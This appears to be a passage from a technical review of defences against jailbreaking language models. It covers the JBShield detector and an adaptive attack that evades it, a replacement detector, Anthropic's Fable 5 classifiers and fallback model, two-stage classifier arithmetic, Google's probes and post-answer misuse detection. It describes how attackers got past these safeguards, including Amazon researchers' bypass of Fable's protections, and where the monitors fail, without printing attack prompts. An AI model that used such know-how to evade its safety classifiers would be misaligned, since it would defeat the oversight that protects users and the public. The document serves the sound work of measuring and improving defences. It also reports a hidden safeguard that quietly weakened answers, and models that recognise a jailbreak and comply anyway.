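| Llama 2 7B | 44.1% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Across all five models, the estimated attack success rate with a hard block is 3.0%, and JBShield's reported rate is 2.6%. Most of the drop from 61% could therefore have come from the detector, and a fixed refusal might have done about as well. On Vicuna 13B and the two Llama models, though, JBShield's rate is lower than the hard-block estimate. The detector may have been especially good at catching the attacks that would have worked, or its detection rates may have differed on the new prompts. The mitigation step may also have acted on prompts that weren't flagged.

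### Two descriptions of the trigger

Zhang and colleagues write that the mitigation step is active only when the detector finds a jailbreak, but elsewhere they say that weakening the jailbreak direction also helps if a prompt gets past the detector. In a further test on plain harmful requests, they kept only the toxic signal and the corresponding half of the mitigation step, so that version can't have needed both signals. In that test, no model gave a harmful answer.

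Derya and Sunar describe two separate triggers. The step adds the toxic direction when the toxic signal fires and subtracts the jailbreak direction when the jailbreak signal fires:

| Signals that fire | Strictly gated step | Step with separate triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Adds one direction and subtracts the other | Adds one direction and subtracts the other |
| Toxic only | Does nothing | Adds the toxic direction |
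| Jailbreak only | Does nothing | Subtracts the jailbreak direction |
| Neither | Does nothing | Does nothing |

They too say elsewhere that the mitigation step acts on prompts detected as jailbreaks, but in their tests it also affected prompts the detector had missed. The detector flagged none of the 88 prompts in the attack that worked best in their main test, yet the mitigation step reduced the number that succeeded from 47 to 27. If the step had acted only on flagged prompts, all 47 would still have succeeded.

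Separate triggers could also explain why JBShield did better than the estimated hard block on three models. But the original tests may not have used separate triggers, since the two teams may have run different versions. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so another researcher could check.

Separate triggers also affect harmless users. The detector wouldn't flag a kitchen scene that sets off only the jailbreak signal, but the mitigation step would still change the model's hidden states. The detector's false positive rate would then understate how many harmless requests the defence affects. A tester would have to record each signal separately and compare the defended model's answers with those of the undefended model.

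JBShield changed scores on the exam-style benchmark MMLU by less than 2%. Exam questions probably trigger the detector rarely, so we can learn little from this result about how the mitigation step changes an answer when it does act. Zhang and colleagues intended the step to produce a safe answer suited to the request, but they don't report how many of the safe outputs were useful answers, refusals or broken text.

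Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation that removed one half of the mitigation step at a time. Average attack success rose from 2.6% to 12% without the toxic half and to 13% without the jailbreak half. The detector was the same in each case, so its misses can't easily explain the increase. The ablation therefore gives some evidence about the mitigation step itself, although they didn't run a forced-on test.

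The importance of each half of the mitigation step depended on the model. On Vicuna 13B, removing the jailbreak half raised attack success from 0.2% to 17%, while removing the toxic half raised it only to 2%. On Mistral, attacks using indirect clues never succeeded against the full step but always succeeded if either half was missing.

The exception is optimised gibberish on Mistral, which succeeded 36% of the time against the full mitigation step but only 20% of the time with either half removed. Each test used about 50 prompts, so the difference is about 18 successes against 10, which could be chance. If Zhang and colleagues generated new prompts for each version, some of the difference may also come from the attack.

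### An attacker who knows the defence

Zhang and colleagues had also tested JBShield against adaptive attackers. They modified three existing attacks to target it and made 50 prompts with each attack for every model. None of the 150 prompts worked on Llama 3. The highest success rates for any attack were 18% on Vicuna 7B and 14% on Mistral. (Their text gives the average for one of the attacks as 0.4%, but the individual results average 3.6%.)

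Derya and Sunar note that the paper gives few details of these attacks and that they found no public code for them. They therefore developed their own attack on Llama 3, with full knowledge of the model and of JBShield. A prompt had to avoid being flagged and also overcome the model's refusal.

| Test on Llama 3 | Success against the detector | Success with the mitigation step |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the main test | 53.4% | 30.7% |
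| Range over five versions of the test | 40.6% to 53.4% | 23.5% to 30.7% |
| Range with 10 to 50 calibration prompts per class | 43.6% to 64.1% | 26.4% to 38.0% |

The last row shows that the weakness didn't depend on one unlucky choice of calibration prompts. Derya and Sunar repeated the attack each time they recalibrated JBShield. The attack did best against the version with 40 prompts per class, so collecting more examples alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

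The percentages leave out requests where the attack produced no candidate prompt. The main test had 100 requests and 88 candidates, so the attacker succeeded on 47% of all requests against the detector and 27% with the mitigation step. For the 88 candidates, the 95% intervals for the success rate are about 43% to 63% against the detector and 22% to 41% with the mitigation step. Both intervals are wide but far from the original zero.

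This test also measures how well the mitigation step handles jailbreaks that the detector misses. The step failed on 27 of the 47 jailbreaks that succeeded without it, or 57%, assuming that it didn't create any new harmful answers. The attack targeted the detector and the model's refusals, so an attacker who also targeted the mitigation step might succeed more often. If the step had run only when the detector flagged a prompt, the attack's success rate would have stayed at 53.4%.

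The original result of zero and the later result of 53.4% are consistent. Derya and Sunar also found that a standard version of one attack didn't evade JBShield in their tests. Zhang and colleagues had shown that three particular attacks failed on Llama 3, which didn't rule out that a better attack would succeed.

### A replacement for the detector

Derya and Sunar then built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It compares a prompt's hidden states with a refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. This gives the 15 measurements mentioned earlier, which form a "fingerprint" of the prompt.

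RTV calculates how far the fingerprint *f* is from the average *μ* of a group of known prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Σ records how much each measurement varies and which ones tend to vary together. With only one measurement, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. With more than one, *d* can also be large when each value is ordinary but the combination is unusual. Suppose two measurements each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with values (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, but one with values (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, because one measurement is rarely above average when the other is below.

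The detector measures a prompt's distance from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of plain harmful requests, and flags the prompt if both distances are above the same threshold. A plain harmful request should therefore pass, leaving the model to refuse it. Calibration used 100 prompts from each group and no jailbreaks, which is an advantage over JBShield when the builder doesn't know what attacks to expect.

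Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield, along with 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts. The area under the ROC curve was 0.99. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, counting flags on both harmless and plain harmful prompts, RTV caught all 164 attacks, but it caught only 81% at a rate of 1%. In a separate check with the same number of calibration prompts, RTV flagged 7% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the plain harmful ones.

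An area of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because Derya and Sunar designed RTV by studying this attack. They chose layers where its prompts looked unusual, and the 164 test prompts are all variations on the same method. Results on older attacks were more mixed. Against 50 prompts from each of nine attacks, RTV caught every prompt from five of them, 96% of the jailbreaks shared online, 88% of the optimised gibberish, 72% of the evolved templates and 58% of the prompts refined by a language model. JBShield's published detection rates for the last three were 98%, 97% and 77%, but it was calibrated on examples of each attack.

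The adaptive test is stronger evidence for RTV. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, so the 95% interval for its success rate is about 3% to 14%. Most attempts used nearly all of their 600 search steps, while the successful ones took 181 on average. Derya and Sunar take this as a sign that a few requests are easy and that more steps wouldn't help much with the rest. However, they chose the attack's main setting in a pilot on 20 prompts, and the best value was at the edge of the range they tried, so a wider search might have found a stronger attack.

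RTV's developers designed and ran this test themselves, as JBShield's developers did when they reported zero on the same model. Such a test can show that a defence resists the attacks its developers thought of, but not how it would hold up against someone with a different method and a stronger motive to break it. The 7% attack success rate at least shows that RTV's developers looked hard enough to find some failures. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that other researchers have defeated detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to raw hidden states, though with access that ordinary users don't have. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama 3, and the choice of layers would have to change for a model with a different number of layers.

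RTV has no mitigation step. A builder could combine it with JBShield's, but RTV flags different prompts and doesn't produce the toxic and jailbreak signals. The builder would have to choose a new trigger and then measure the mitigation step again on the prompts that RTV flags.

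## How deployed systems are built and measured

Other researchers could retest JBShield because it works on open models. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial system, so they depend heavily on the figures its developer publishes. Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because its developer, Anthropic, has published many such figures and has changed the model's safeguards several times since its release.

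Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use, but has stronger safeguards. Its detector is a set of classifiers that look for requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. At launch, Anthropic's apps passed a flagged request to a fallback model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

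The same flag can also lead to a hard block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they set up the fallback. App users can also turn the fallback off. Results for Fable with the fallback may therefore not apply to people who use Fable without it.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers flag some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, so fewer harmful ones get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

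For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Flag all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Flag it until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but flag a large fraction |
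| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, asking about past vulnerabilities | Allow it, although the margin catches some |

A consultant hired by a bank to test its defences falls into the second category. The classifier is supposed to flag this work, even though the consultant means no harm.

The margin makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 harmless requests, 40 because they fall inside the margin and 10 by mistake. The false positive rate is 5% if all 50 count, but 1% if only the 10 mistakes do. Anthropic uses the narrower meaning in the system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, where it defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". The card reports a wider safety margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

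The margin also complicates counting jailbreaks. A prompt that gets past the classifier may only unlock something inside the margin, which is very unlikely to do harm. Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor in this sense. It distinguishes these from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them. If testers counted every evasion as a success, widening the margin could make a system look weaker, because there would be more harmless requests that could evade the classifier.

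### From launch to Fable 5.2

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that detected work to develop frontier AI models and made the model's answers less effective without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the system card described this restriction. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called losing access in this way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible by openly sending flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8 from that week.

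*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. According to the company, a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and cause very few false alarms. The trade-off is real, since a notice tells attackers as well as honest users that the detector fired. But a hidden mitigation step also undermines measurement, because an evaluator who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak at the task or the safeguard made the answer worse.

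On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

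The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The next large change reduced false alarms. At launch, the classifiers flagged almost all biology questions. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should flag and allow, then used the new rules to produce training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now rarely see a fallback, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger one.

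Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to a blog post by Kelly for the software company Waxell, Anthropic said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards.

Fable 5.2, released in November, has these safeguards in Anthropic's apps:

| What the classifiers detect | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
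| Much dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Hard block |

An earlier version of Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still listed attempts to extract the reasoning among the requests that could go to Opus. Anthropic may have decided against a fallback for these requests because Opus's reasoning would also be useful to a competitor.

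The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so they may flag something the user didn't write. A test that uses only typed prompts would miss these false alarms. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request in turn. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards if the standard ones interfere with legitimate work.

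Anthropic also charges for refusals triggered by the biology, distillation and model-development classifiers, even if Fable hasn't produced any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Attackers have to pay for each repeated attempt, but so does a biologist whom the classifier flags by mistake. Anthropic says these three categories have the lowest false positive rates.

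### What each figure counts

The published figures measure quite different things:

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | All fallbacks, correct or mistaken, in early use | The rate per request, and the rate in any one field |
| No progress on offensive cyber tasks | Plain requests, with a hard block in place of the fallback | Attempts to evade the classifiers, and anything Opus might answer |
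| 5.4% attack success | An automated attacker on mostly simple cyber tasks | Other attackers and more realistic tasks |
| Over 99% blocked | The one technique in Amazon's report | Other techniques, and false alarms |
| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Flags on biology requests in Anthropic's testing | Whether the detector now misses more harmful requests |

The Hacker News (2026) points out that the 5% figure includes genuine blocks, so it is an upper bound on total disruption, not a false positive rate. The rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or requests. Suppose the detector flags the eleventh request in 50 of 1,000 sessions, each with 20 requests. Then 5% of sessions have a fallback, but the detector flagged only 50 of 20,000 requests (0.25%). In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back, so Opus could answer the last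 ten requests in each of those sessions, or 2.5% of all requests.

The tests in which Fable made no progress on cyber tasks show that the detector recognises undisguised requests. In another test, an outside partner added 30 public jailbreak techniques to requests for help with a cyberattack, and Fable complied with none of the requests. These techniques were also not designed to evade Fable's classifiers.

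The 5.4% figure comes from a harder test, in which an automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever the system blocked it. SC Media reports a 56.6% attack success rate for Opus 4.8. Fable as a whole resisted this attacker better, but the two systems have different models as well as different safeguards. Opus 4.8 was also the fallback. It doesn't reliably refuse, and an attacker who wanted only one of these simple tasks could have used it instead, so the fallback's safety depends on how little harm Opus can do.

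Human testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws, without discovering a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

The 99% figure is for a classifier that Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Like JBShield, which was calibrated on examples of each attack, the classifier was prepared for the attack it was tested on. The result shows that the fix worked, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new techniques. Anthropic also says that the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, so the attack success rate may be lower than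 the remaining share of under 1%.

The 85% reduction in biology fallbacks should be reported with a detection rate. Suppose that, of 100 fallbacks before the update, 90 were on harmless requests and 10 on dangerous ones. After the update there are 15. If these include all 10 dangerous requests, false alarms have fallen from 90 to 5 and the classifier still catches every dangerous request it caught before. If they include only 7, false alarms have fallen from 90 to 8, but three dangerous requests now reach Fable. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring but doesn't give a detection rate.

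### Judging a fallback by capability gain

After Amazon's report, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the capabilities that set Fable apart.

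A simple attack success rate counts the Amazon technique as a success because the detector missed a request it should have flagged, but a measure of capability gain does not, because the technique gave the attacker nothing new. Passing a flagged request to Opus 4.8 as a fallback also gives an attacker nothing new, since anyone can already use that model. The fallback can therefore be acceptable even if an attacker can jailbreak Opus, provided that releasing Opus was acceptable.

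How much protection the fallback from Fable to Opus adds depends on what each model can do. If Fable can do something dangerous that Opus can't, the fallback removes that extra danger, provided the detector catches the request. If Opus can do it too, the fallback offers no protection beyond Opus's own safeguards.

Anthropic's test compared the models on vulnerabilities that Fable had already found, so it supports a narrower conclusion than it might seem to. With the same technique, Fable might have found harder vulnerabilities in other software, where its greater ability would matter. To measure how much the jailbreak adds beyond what weaker models can do, a tester would use it on tasks that range from easy to very hard and see where the weaker models fall behind.

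Anthropic has proposed four criteria for rating the severity of a jailbreak, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth: how many different tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
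| Ease of weaponisation: the effort needed to turn it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain it | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other criteria. Assessors can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to underestimate the risk, but they can't lower it. Based on Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings, that technique would presumably be at level 0.

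A jailbreak's rating depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond to one report. But if several companies release models with the same dangerous capability, a jailbreak of any one of them could get a low score because it adds little to what the others already provide. Someone still has to judge whether the models together are too dangerous.

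### What outside evaluators found

Outside evaluators had trouble working out which model they were testing. Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results from June.

Vals AI, which runs tests of economically useful work, scored Fable both with Opus's answers to the requests that Fable refused and with those requests counted as failures. The overall index was nearly the same either way, at 75.14% with Opus's answers and 74.92% without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus's answers and 55.56% without them.

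The gap between the two GPQA scores consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have stopped at least 37.6% of the GPQA questions. Most people would call these exam questions harmless, so this figure is a minimum for the false positive rate on them. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, and Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are all compatible with fallbacks in under 5% of ordinary sessions, because most people rarely ask about these subjects.

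The GPQA result also shows how much a fallback can help people whom the detector flags by mistake. A hard block would have left more than a third of the questions unanswered, but with Opus answering them in Fable's place, the overall score was still the second highest on that test.

The fallback did less well on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work with computer tools, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus took over. The evaluators said that the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, which would give a combined rate of about 21%, but they reported 22.0%. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of tasks. The tasks that triggered a switch may also have been harder, so the fallback may not account for the whole difference between 22.8% and 17.6%. Running Opus on the same tasks from the start, and Mythos 5 without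 the relevant safeguards, would give a better comparison.

The Batch also complains that Fable is a "moving target", since Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time. Any score, including a security result, may therefore go out of date, so testers should record the date and repeat the test after each change. Another evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, declined to run its private tests because Anthropic keeps all Fable prompts and answers for 30 days.

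Anthropic has acknowledged most of these problems. It said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests, which it had accepted to release the model sooner. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The August and September changes addressed the two fields with the most complaints from evaluators. Anthropic now publishes Fable's benchmark scores with the safeguards on unless it says otherwise, so the scores are closer to the performance users get. It says it needs to keep the data to find attacks that spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. It is also developing a version of its monitoring for data that stays in a customer's own systems.

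### The arithmetic of two-stage detection

In the two-stage detectors described earlier, a strong classifier examines only what a cheap one has passed on. If the system flags only what both stages flag:

detection rate = *d*₁ × *d*₂

false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Here *d*₁ and *f*₁ are the first stage's rates on all traffic, and *d*₂ and *f*₂ are the second stage's rates on the exchanges it receives. The two classifiers' costs are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on.

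Suppose a million requests include 100 jailbreaks. The first stage flags 98% of jailbreaks and 10% of harmless requests. Of those, the second stage flags 95% of the jailbreaks and 0.5% of the harmless requests:

| | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Passed to the second stage | 98 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by both stages | 93 | 500 |

The whole detector detects 93% of jailbreaks and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. About one in six flags is a real jailbreak, even though jailbreaks are very rare in this traffic.

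A builder who measures the second stage on ordinary traffic can't multiply the two stages' false positive rates to get the final rate. Suppose the second stage, used alone, flags 0.1% of all harmless requests, or about 1,000. If the two stages made independent mistakes, the first stage would flag only 100 of those, and the final false positive rate would be 0.01%. But if the strong second-stage classifier flags a harmless request, the weak first-stage one probably will too. If the first stage flags all 1,000, the final rate is still 0.1%, ten times the multiplied rate.

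The final false positive rate and detection rate can't be higher than the corresponding rates of either stage on the same traffic. If the first stage catches 80% of jailbreaks, the whole detector can catch at most 80%, however good the second stage is.

### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues measured several generations of Anthropic's classifiers, which guarded earlier Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* in 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. They reported that it refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased compute use by 23%.

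Some attackers got past these classifiers by making the response look innocent when read without the prompt. The next version therefore used a single "exchange classifier", which reads the two together. This took 50% more compute, so Anthropic then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it.

The final version replaced that first stage with a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model, while adding almost no computation.

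| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Testers' attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

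In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. It therefore accounted for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as this system, but the two-stage arrangement accounts for only part of that saving, because a newer and more efficient second classifier had already cut compute to a third.

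Anthropic ran the final system's classifiers in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The system passed 5.5% of traffic to its second stage and flagged 0.05%, so it would have refused about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that reached that stage. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, but these are probably a small part of it, for the base-rate reasons described earlier.

The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the reduction look like almost 90%. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it, so its main advantage is that it costs less to run.

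The evidence on security is also less decisive than the vulnerability counts suggest. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate per attempt, they would have found 3.7 on average. If discoveries occur at random, the chance of finding no more than one at that rate would be about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is practically indistinguishable from two in 226,000.

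Attempts also vary in effort, since one might be a careful new idea and another a small change to the previous prompt. Results depend on who does the testing, too. Nobody in the bug bounty for the third system found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions, but experts outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A builder should therefore report the testers' skill and tools as well as the hours they spent.

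OpenAI's GPT-5 system of 2025 also used two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first checked whether the content was about biology, and a classifier that needed more compute then examined the content the first stage had flagged. Detecting a topic is simpler than detecting a jailbreak, but a topic filter also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

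### Google's probes and a second threshold

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a different arrangement at Google, in which a probe reads the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and immediately flags those that score above an upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, which decides whether to flag them.

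Suppose 1,000 attacks reach such a system. The probe gives 700 of them high scores, 250 middling scores and 50 low scores, and the language model catches 90% of the middling ones:

detection rate = 70% + 25% × 90% = 92.5%

Google's system runs the language model only when the probe is uncertain. This saves compute, but the language model can't catch the 50 attacks with low scores or correct a false alarm with a high score. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, every refusal depends partly on the second stage.

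These are the error rates for the language model alone, for the probe Google selected and for a basic probe:

| Test prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Basic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Plain attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts, missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
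| Existing jailbreaks, missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks that a language model rewrote as stories, missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted error | 2.0% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

The basic probe averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a prompt that contains several whole code repositories. The selected probe averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't lower the score. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. Training on long ones also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

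The weighted error in the last row counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare in real traffic, so it shouldn't be read as a miss rate. This weighting is why the selected probe has a weighted error of only 2.6% even though it missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. A builder most concerned about disguised attacks would need to check the row for rewritten attacks separately.

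The combined system, in which the language model decided about 8% of cases, had a lower weighted error than either part alone. A combination that cost about one-fiftieth as much as the language model also outperformed it. The uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the ranking isn't firm, but the saving is large enough to matter even if the accuracy is only equal. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

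### A detector that runs after the answer

In October 2026 Anthropic described another detector for Fable 5, one that doesn't block anything. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation just after it responds. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This needs little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

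Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another detector. If that classifier caught 80% of all misuse and made no false alarms, self-assessment would catch at least 62% of it (78% of 80%), and more if it also flagged cases that the classifier missed. Anthropic says self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

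A 1% false positive rate would be very high for a hard block on all traffic, twenty times the share that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused. It may be tolerable here because the flag doesn't interrupt the user and reviewers can use the priority score to decide where to start.

A detector can ask a model that has just answered a harmful request whether the request was harmful. Ding and colleagues found that models often recognise a jailbreak and answer it anyway, so the model can still judge the request correctly. An adaptive attacker would try to influence both the answer and the judgement, so a test of this detector should measure it on conversations where the jailbreak worked.
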